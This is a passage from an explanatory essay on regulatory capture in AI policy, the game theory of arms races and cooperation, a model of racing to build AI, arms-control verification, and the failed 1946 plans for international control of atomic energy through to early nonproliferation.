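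Congress had already made the industry's growth one of this regulator's goals, so companies hardly needed to capture it. The arrangement did not lead to the disaster that critics feared, and defenders of the liability cap can argue that it saved lives wherever a reactor replaced a coal plant. But insurers refused to cover more than $60 million, which was evidence of how little anyone knew about the danger, and the cap allowed companies to build anyway. The good safety record that followed does not show that the risk was sensible, because it could also have been the result of luck.

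### The evidence on AI

For AI, it is much easier to show that companies have influence than that they have captured the rules. Wei and colleagues call a policy captured only if it goes against the public interest because of industry influence. Most of their interviewees did not think that American policy met this test in early 2024, though many worried about how much influence companies had. The test is also hard to apply, because the interviewees named 14 goals that AI regulation might serve. Most of them feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed the danger that Stigler emphasized, that companies would use regulation against their competitors. One of these three thought that legal barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

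Later researchers have been more alarmed. Birhane and colleagues looked for 27 mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles about the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and found 249 instances. The most common were attempts to shape public debate, often by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and violations or contentious readings of existing laws. The count depends on what journalists chose to report, and it can include correct arguments, since some rules do slow innovation. The study was not designed to measure how far capture has gone.

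American agencies generally have to invite and consider public comments on a proposed rule, and some scholars suspect that companies use this process to overwhelm regulators with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by counting the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments from 40 federal consultations related to AI. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from companies. Universities cited about eight times as much research as companies did. These results suggest that any advantage companies have in shaping the rules does not come from the volume of evidence in their public comments.

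Companies may not need to submit public comments to shape rules, because they have other ways to reach officials. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission in 2023 were with industry. Public comments may also matter less than they appear to. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the instances where they referred to comments.

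Some of this influence improves the rules. Companies know which safety tests are feasible and what they cost, and a badly designed rule can hurt both them and the public. But officials receive the useful and the self-serving information together. The former congressional staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent people who had fought cybercrime for the government, and who gave lawmakers real expertise mixed with points that suited the company.

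Companies also disagree, so officials can check one company's claims against another's. Some AI developers would rather the law put duties on the businesses that deploy their models than on themselves, and those businesses have the opposite interest. In the chemical industry, some companies eventually backed limits on their own products. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules to shut out competitors, and many other groups could put pressure on an AI regulator. AI may threaten the incomes of schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies, for example. These groups could offset pressure from AI companies, but they would also be defending their own interests.

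Disagreement among companies protects the public only on questions where some company gains by contradicting the others. It didn't in 1957, when the companies that wanted to build reactors all stood to gain from limited liability. Trade associations can also make an industry look more united than it is. According to Wei and colleagues, larger members may have more say over an association's positions, and the associations have generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. One of the experts called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments often defer to it.

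## Why do states compete when all would gain from restraint?

A government with patient voters and the strength to resist its own companies still has to worry about other governments. No world authority can force states to keep their promises, so a state that gives up a dangerous technology may find that its rivals have kept it. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explained how this can leave all states worse off, even when they would all be happy to keep things as they are. He began with two simple games.

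### Two kinds of race

The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau. Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he eats the rabbit and the others go hungry. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates. The tables show both games for two states that can either build a new weapon or hold back. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

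| Stag hunt | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A builds | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A builds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by building no matter what the other does, so both build and get 1 each when they could have had 3. In the stag hunt, A does better by holding back if B does too. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that B will. But if being the only unarmed state leaves A with −10 instead of 0, A needs to be about 85% sure. Jervis thought this fear of being exploited did more than anything else to keep states from cooperating.

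The stag hunt fits a technology that a state wants only because others might get it. If two governments both believe that an advanced AI system would be too dangerous for even its owner to control, neither gains by building it alone. The prisoner's dilemma fits a technology that benefits a state most when no other state has it, such as a tool for breaking into other countries' computers. Governments can disagree about which game they are in, and can overlook the option of restraint. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memo about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but omitted the case where neither did.

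### Elections and broken agreements

States usually deal with each other more than once, which can make cooperation worthwhile even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each government holds back as long as the other does, but builds forever after the other has cheated. Let R be the payoff in each period when both hold back, T the payoff from building alone, and P the payoff when both build. With a discount factor δ, holding back forever is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth T once and P in every later period, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if

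δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

In the table, T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, so the discount factor must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 values lasting cooperation at 30 and cheating at 14, so it keeps the agreement.

Now suppose this government counts only the gains it makes while in office, and has a 50% chance of staying in office each period. Its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. Cooperation is worth about 5.5 and cheating about 5.8, so it cheats, although its country would gain from keeping the agreement. A government's short horizon can therefore undo an international agreement even if the other government is secure, because the secure government will expect the other to cheat and will build as well.

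The result is sensitive to the numbers. With a 56% chance of survival, the government would keep the agreement. An even chance is realistic only if a period is about as long as a term of office. If the rival can discover cheating and respond within months, the government will probably still be in power to suffer the consequences. If the rival takes two periods to notice, however, the cheater collects 5 twice, and the discount factor needed for cooperation rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. Good verification (checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement) can therefore make up for some impatience.

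Leaders may also care about their party, their reputation or the country they leave behind, which would make them look further ahead. But they cannot bind their successors. Jervis lists this among the reasons cooperation is harder in international politics than in the stag hunt, because a state that is content now may later have different leaders and ambitions.

### The security dilemma

Much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe, a problem Jervis calls the security dilemma. By contrast, a person who puts bars on her windows does not make her neighbors less safe.

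Britain, for example, needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that the fleet could allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas British naval superiority posed no such risk to Germany. Jervis thinks Grey was half right. The German fleet was meant for use against Britain, but the British overlooked how easily their own ships could seize German colonies and trade.

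Governments make the dilemma worse when they don't notice it. A government that thinks its own weapons are obviously defensive will take a neighbor's alarm as a sign of bad intentions. At a Senate hearing on the treaty that founded NATO, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that felt threatened by the treaty should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them.

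The severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defense is easier, and on whether other states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

| | Attack is easier | Defense is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and have reason to strike first | States threaten each other somewhat, but all can be fairly secure |
| Weapons look different | Aggression is possible, but other states get a warning | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

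Leaders' beliefs about a technology can matter more than what it actually does. Before 1914, most European leaders thought that whoever attacked first would win quickly, so they raced to arm and then to mobilize. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an enormous advantage. Jervis argues that Europe could have been in the safest of the four situations if its leaders had understood the weapons they already had. Such mistakes are especially likely with a new technology, because nobody has yet seen it used in a war.

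### A race to build AI first

In Jervis's examples, the danger comes from other states, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the technology itself is the danger. Several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

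A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, n teams will all choose a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if this comes to more than 1. The formulas for better-informed teams are more complicated. For a maximum capability of 2, they give the following chances of disaster:

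| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity (e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Reducing enmity never makes the race more dangerous, because teams that mind losing less have less reason to risk disaster to win. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. For example, with enmity at half its maximum and a maximum capability of 4, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

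The model's most surprising result is that teams have less reason to take risks when they don't know each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to take risks to catch up, and a leading team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners to stay ahead. This is limited evidence against openness between rivals, because the model covers only knowledge of capabilities and the teams have no agreement to check. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement requires.

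The model shows that a race can produce a high risk of disaster even when every team fears one. It assumes that the winner takes everything and that teams choose their precautions only once. Its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured how hostile real AI developers are to one another or how much speed they gain by neglecting safety.

### When nobody knows where disaster begins

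Fear of a common disaster ought to help states cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested when it does. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at a euro each. Every chip paid 5 cents to everyone in the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost 15 euros. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

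Eight of the ten groups in this version avoided the loss. When the size of the loss was uncertain, between 10 and 20 euros, all ten groups avoided it. But when the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed, and groups bought only 77 chips on average, compared with 151 when they knew the threshold. All 20 groups that played with an uncertain threshold, including those for whom the size of the loss was also uncertain, suffered the loss. Sixteen of them had been certain to suffer it, and the other four had at least an 80% chance of it.

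A known threshold turns the game into something like a stag hunt. If everyone else buys 15 chips, a student who buys none saves 6 euros but causes every student to lose 15. With an uncertain threshold, each chip beyond the hundredth reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to each student, and the chip's ordinary benefit brings the total to 20 cents. An expensive chip is worth 2 euros to the group but only 20 cents to the student who pays a euro for it, so the students are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

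Students' promises also became less reliable when they did not know the threshold. About four in five bought fewer chips than they had pledged, while 98% of those who knew the threshold bought at least as many as pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in climate policy, where governments agreed to limit warming to 2°C and then pledged too little to meet that limit.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, a follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg, found that cooperation succeeds up to a certain amount of uncertainty and fails beyond it. With the payoffs of their earlier experiment, an expensive chip would pay for itself only if the threshold lay within a range of about 16 chips, instead of 100. Research could therefore change behavior, but only if it narrows the range a lot. Governments can also change the payoffs. For example, restricting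 trade with countries that stay out of a treaty can make joining worthwhile even if nobody knows where the threshold is.

The students played once, for small sums, and had no way to punish each other, so real governments may do better. But they are unlikely to know the threshold. No government knows, for example, how capable an AI system has to be before a mistake becomes irreversible.

### The trouble with inspections

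The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, so states have a lot to gain from a deal that limits arms, and they could check for cheating by letting each other's inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, therefore doubt that fear of cheating is enough to explain the lack of such deals. Inspection can also put a state at risk, because inspectors who see enough to confirm that it isn't cheating may also see how to attack it.

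An agreement can therefore work only if inspections reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Suppose a state will cheat unless it has at least a 60% chance of getting caught. If inspections thorough enough to catch 50% of violations already expose its defenses, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides, even though both would be better off with an agreement.

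Iraq in the 1990s is a tragic example. It had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programs also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents on earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

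The same problem determined what the great powers could limit between the world wars. Warships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies could count them, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so nobody could verify limits on air forces without inspecting the factories. Britain refused such inspections, partly because they would have revealed how few supplies its forces had. The naval treaties restrained the building of large warships for over a decade, while competition in other arms continued.

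Better methods of inspection can make an agreement possible. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that inspectors should be able to go anywhere at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realized that they couldn't accept their own proposal, because it would expose their military secrets. They then proposed to watch a single missile factory with a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the details of other missiles. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

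Coe and Vaynman's explanation covers very different cases, and the arms races they examine account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. However, historians can judge how risky an inspection seemed only from what officials said, and officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons may also cite the risk of spying.

For AI, both conditions look difficult to meet. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check, but according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), no comparable method can detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. A data center may also contain trade secrets or military software unrelated to the agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters and designing the inspections to protect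 trade secrets. Governments could begin with something less intrusive, such as the shared, anonymous channels for reporting AI incidents described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). These would give each country some information about the others' projects without revealing the most sensitive details, but could not prove that nobody was cheating.

### Competing for companies

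States also compete for investment, sometimes by offering lighter rules. Suppose any one of ten countries can attract $2 billion of investment from the others by relaxing its safety rules for AI, but doing so adds $6 billion of expected damage, spread evenly among all ten. The country that relaxes its rules bears only $600 million of that damage, so it gains $1.4 billion overall. If all ten relax their rules, none attracts investment from the others, and each bears $6 billion of damage. This is the same collective-action problem as the ten households and their flood wall, except that here each country gains by adding to a common danger.

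Companies do sometimes move to avoid strict rules. Shipowners, for example, have long registered vessels in Panama or Liberia because the rules at home are stricter and more expensive to follow. But competition can also make rules stricter. Carmakers that wanted to sell in California had to meet its emission limits, which other American states later adopted. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). It is more likely when a government can apply its rules to everything sold in its market. A government can test an AI product before its citizens use it, but it has little control over an accident during training in another country, or over a system that foreign criminals use against it.

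Rivalry over security can make governments even less willing to bind themselves. In *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, Reddy (2026) describes a vicious circle he calls the "Sinking Floor". Insecure states refuse binding commitments, which weakens the agreements they do reach. States don't trust weak agreements, so they stay insecure. They also invest in their own AI industries, which alarms their rivals into doing the same. Public demand for oversight can interrupt this, but usually only after the harm has become visible, and lobbying grows along with investment. Reddy diagrams how these pressures interact but does not try to measure them, and he gives no examples of AI companies moving to escape regulation.

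*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that a common forum for the main AI-producing states might reduce the temptation to undercut each other. The forum would work best if members applied the same rules to imports from non-members.

### Realists and institutionalists

Realists, who believe that the lack of a world authority forces states to put their own security first, conclude that restraint will fail when it matters most. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that the hostility that makes states want arms control also prevents them from achieving it. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American think tank, adds that hostile states will not limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. It also complains that American governments tend to overlook the other side's violations because they are so keen to protect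 an agreement.

Realists have some historical support. Everyone could see whether Japan was keeping to the naval treaties, but it still announced in 1934 that it would leave them. A state can change its mind even if inspections show what it is doing. Jervis himself warned against seeing the security dilemma everywhere. In the 1930s British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom they could reassure, and this policy helped lead to a war that devastated Europe.

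Institutionalists accept that no authority stands above states but argue that treaties, inspections and regular meetings can change what states expect from each other. Jervis's later article *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation* argues that realists and institutionalists really disagree about how much conflict is unnecessary, given that states are seeking security, rather than about how much conflict there is. In a stag hunt, a race between two states is a mistake that better information could prevent, but reassurance will not help if one state wants to dominate the other.

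Institutions can also make cheating less profitable. Jervis recommends breaking a large deal into a series of small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats and both have more to gain by continuing. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (Kranz, 2026) proposes a trade system that would work even when cheating is hard to detect. Importers must buy certificates that their own country's exporters earn. If another country secretly subsidizes its goods to undercut domestic producers, the certificate price automatically rises and cancels out the advantage. A similar system for weapons would be much harder to design, because a price change cannot make up for the losses of a state that has been attacked.

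Wolfsthal argues in *Why Arms Control?* (2020) that verified agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union arguably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse, though he also credits luck. A realist could answer that better relations made these agreements possible, not the other way round. The missile treaty of 1987 came when the Cold War was already easing, and the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced agreements in 1972, during the thaw known as détente. But better relations may not be the whole explanation. Similar talks had failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to improved satellites, which by 1972 let each side count the other's missile silos without entering its territory.

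## Why did the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy fail?

Between 1944 and 1946, American officials seriously considered giving up the atomic bomb while no other country had one. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied this episode in *International Control of Powerful Technology* for lessons about later technologies, including AI. They begin with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who in 1944 urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating. After meeting Roosevelt, Bohr thought he had made an impression, but Roosevelt mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk.

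On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first bomb test, seven scientists at the University of Chicago tried again with the Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), which historians call the Franck Report after the committee's chairman, James Franck. They warned that the bomb could stay secret for only a few years, because scientists elsewhere already knew the physics, and that an arms race was certain without effective international control. They asked the government to treat the bomb as a matter of "long-range national policy rather than military expediency" (quoted in Vaynman, 2005). They also opposed using it on an inhabited city and wanted a demonstration first (Wellerstein, 2012, *The Uncensored Franck Report*). Ten days later, the committee advising President Truman reaffirmed its decision to use the bomb.

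After Hiroshima, the scientists' idea spread quickly. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the United States needed a plan to present to it.

### Ownership instead of inspection

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes gave the task of planning international control of atomic energy to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee recruited five consultants: the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, three company executives, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity agency. In March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed that a new UN agency own and run every activity that could lead directly to a bomb. Historians usually call this document the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

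The consultants had first considered a simpler plan, in which international inspectors would enforce a ban on atomic weapons, but they unanimously rejected it. Part of the problem was technical, because making fuel for power stations and making explosives for bombs involve largely the same work. If a government could legally run a reactor that produced plutonium, inspectors would have to judge whether it meant to use the plutonium in a bomb. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they were inspecting, because they couldn't search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

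The human and political problems seemed even more serious to the consultants. By one estimate, a single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank as well as check instruments. The consultants doubted that good scientists would take such a job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Governments might bribe or threaten the inspectors, or accuse each other of doing so. The consultants worried most about rivalry between nations, which they called "the heart of the difficulty". As long as competing countries ran dangerous plants, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to cheat too.

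The consultants' Atomic Development Authority would control the materials and plants needed to make a bomb, so it would not have to judge anyone's intentions. It would begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium and taking over the mines. Nobody knew how to produce atomic energy on a large scale without uranium, so any mine outside the Authority's control would be a warning sign, whatever its owner said the ore was for. The Authority would then build and run the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. It would lease fuel to countries and companies for safer work, such as medical research and some power generation. It would also research atomic explosives itself, so that it would recognize new routes to a bomb.

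A government might still seize the plants on its own territory, and the consultants did not expect UN guards to stop an army. They wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries. If one government seized its share, the seizure would warn the others, and they would not be far behind because they would have similar facilities within their own borders.

The plan also relied on a technical fix that did not work. The Authority would "denature" the fuel it leased out by mixing in another form of the same element to make it useless for bombs. The consultants admitted that a country could reverse this, but they thought it might take two or three years to turn the fuel from one power reactor into a few weapons. Within two weeks of publication, critics had raised so many doubts that General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, convened a group of its scientists to investigate,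 according to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe point out that later experience has not supported the idea. If the Authority had been created, it would probably have had to inspect many national reactors closely, which the consultants had hoped to avoid.

### Baruch and Gromyko

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan at the UN. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and changed it in several ways. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Under his plan, countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan that put American disarmament first.

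| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The Authority owns and runs them | Private companies run them under the Authority's supervision | No international ownership |
| Plants that make bomb material | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | No international ownership |
| Violations | A warning that lets other countries respond | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each country's own laws set the penalties, and the veto stays |
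| American bombs | The US gives them up at a stage to be negotiated | The US keeps them until late in the process | The US destroys them within three months |

In December 1946, ten countries on the commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Since no plan could work without the Soviet Union, diplomats understood the abstentions as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of atomic weapons in the world rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

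### Why the talks failed

Stalin may have wanted a bomb more than an agreement. He committed his country fully to building one after August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and he does not seem to have feared an arms race. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". This is one official's recollection, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. But the Soviet proposal is consistent with Gromyko's recollection. Historians think Moscow expected Washington to reject the proposal and offered it for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American program.

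Many American officials were just as reluctant to give up their monopoly. They were shrinking the army and counted on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. They also expected to stay ahead for years. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he was secretly trying to buy up the world's uranium, but it took only four. His estimate should have looked doubtful even then, since the Soviet Union's annual economic output was about fourteen times the cost of the American bomb project. Secrecy also led officials to overestimate the American arsenal. One war plan from January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when there were about seven.

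Even two willing governments would have struggled to agree on who should go first. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only the secrecy of its research and its uranium to bargain with, and that the United States was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue negotiating. Gromyko's plan would instead have required the United States to destroy its bombs almost at once, with little assurance that the Soviet Union was not secretly building its own.

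Jervis's advice to divide a large deal into small steps was hard to follow here, because it works only if both sides give up something of similar value at each step. Barnard and his fellow consultants left most of the timetable to diplomats, arguing that it would affect whether countries accepted the plan but not whether the plan worked. But they too insisted that control of raw materials come first, and they did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the start. Baruch therefore worsened a problem the plan already had.

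Inspection posed a dilemma that Coe and Vaynman later described, in which the access needed to reassure one side endangers the other. Stalin opposed letting foreign missions into the country. The fear that inspectors could identify targets for an attack had some basis. American generals such as Curtis LeMay and Carl Spaatz favored using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and American planners knew so little about the country that they had great difficulty choosing targets. A survey of Soviet mines and factories would have helped them. Yet the United States had good reason to ask for that much access, as became clear when the Soviet test in 1949 surprised most of its intelligence analysts.

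Politics in Washington explains the form of the American offer better than the failure of the talks. Byrnes had offended powerful members of Congress by excluding them from his atomic diplomacy in late 1945. In February 1946 the discovery of Soviet atomic spies made the public and many officials warier of cooperation. Truman then picked Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and soon regretted the choice.

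Baruch made so much of the veto in public that he had little room to compromise. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a veto in the Security Council would not stop them. Meanwhile, many of the scientists who supported international control were busy with the domestic fight over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy. A better-run process might have produced a fairer offer, but it would not have removed Stalin's objection to foreign inspectors.

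### Could any version have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes and removing one would not have saved the plan. They think agreement would have required a very different world, for example one in which Stalin died in 1945 and a more accommodating leader succeeded him, or one in which the United States and the Soviet Union had equal forces and could more easily find a balanced deal. Even then, monitoring would have been difficult, and a political change on either side could have ended the agreement within a few years.

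Wallace's criticism implies that the Soviet Union might have responded better to an offer that asked both sides for comparable concessions from the start. Nobody tested this. By mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up hope of an agreement and, like the Soviet government, was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Gromyko also recalled that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If Stalin wanted a bomb partly because he expected the United States to keep its own, the two governments were in something like a stag hunt, and a convincing American offer might have changed his mind.

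The evidence still favors the view that the 1946 plan had little chance of success. The Soviet bomb program began during the war, before the United States had a bomb to give up, and Stalin believed he could catch up. A fairer timetable would not have solved the problem of inspection. But all the obstacles were present together in this single case, so it cannot show how much each one mattered. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The events of 1946 do not settle this, since Stalin objected to foreign inspectors as well as to foreign ownership.

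### Foresight without agreement

One encouraging lesson Zaidi and Dafoe draw for other powerful technologies is that governments may adopt proposals that would normally look naive if a technology is frightening enough and people have recently lived through a catastrophe. No other weapon in the 1940s prompted a serious plan for an international body to own the means of making it.

But support for such plans can be shallow. Some officials backed international control because it was popular, or because they expected to blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. Baruch supported it only on terms that required little sacrifice from the United States. The backing of hard-headed officials is valuable but unreliable. Zaidi and Dafoe recommend building a coalition broad enough to survive when some of these officials change their minds.

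Another suggestion is to look for allies among officials who are about to leave office. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had once wanted the Soviet Union to liberalize its government in return for atomic information. In September 1945, shortly before retiring, he urged the cabinet to approach Moscow directly and offer to share peaceful atomic technology if the Soviet Union did not build a bomb. He had little left to lose, which fits the view that political careers shorten politicians' horizons. But a retiring official cannot carry out the policy he recommends, and Stimson had not worked out how either side would check that the other was keeping its promise.

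Most American officials who doubted the need for control looked no more than about a decade ahead, and Zaidi and Dafoe list leaders who looked much further ahead among the changes that might have made agreement possible. But not everyone who took a longer view favored cooperation. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war as part of a plan for world peace. One person who heard him speak remembered him calling for a nuclear attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb, on the grounds that a later war between two nuclear powers would be infinitely worse. Russell and Bohr feared much the same future, but neither had a way to make Truman and Stalin trust each other.

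## How was the spread of nuclear weapons slowed after 1946?

On 21 March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted" by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. In a later answer, he said that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have the weapons in the 1970s (Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). In the view of the Medford Mail Tribune (1963), the fear of leaving this danger to a future president kept Kennedy negotiating after years of failure.

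Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) estimates the size of each arsenal at the beginning of 2026, including retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

| Country | First nuclear test | Warheads, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 5,042 |
| Russia (Soviet Union until 1991) | 1949 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 |
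| France | 1960 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 620 |
| India | 1974 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 |
| Israel | None acknowledged | 90 |

South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union. But the difference between Kennedy's figure of 25 nuclear-armed countries and today's nine does not measure what policy achieved, because Kennedy was describing what might happen, and some countries that could have built a bomb never wanted one.

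### Reactors in return for inspections

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, seven years after the Baruch Plan failed, President Eisenhower made a much more modest proposal. The nuclear powers would give uranium to an international agency, which would distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. It never became an important store of uranium, because countries preferred to buy directly from suppliers, but it began checking that civilian material did not end up in bombs. Buyers accepted these checks, called safeguards, because they wanted the technology. The United States gained customers for its reactor industry and some influence over how other countries used their reactors.

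Safeguards work like a bank audit. Operators keep accounts of their nuclear material, and inspectors count fuel rods, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the accounts. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, and tries to detect a loss of that size in time for other governments to react. This is fairly easy at a power station, where the fuel comes in rods, but much harder at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1%, 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, could go missing within the margin of error.

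For decades, inspectors saw little beyond what governments declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear weapons program, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, but signing it is voluntary.

Atoms for Peace may also have helped some countries toward the bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States. It had promised both countries to use them only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. Defenders of the program can answer that several countries were ready to sell reactors by the late 1950s, so if the United States had refused, others would mostly have made the sales with fewer conditions.

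### A treaty that parents wanted

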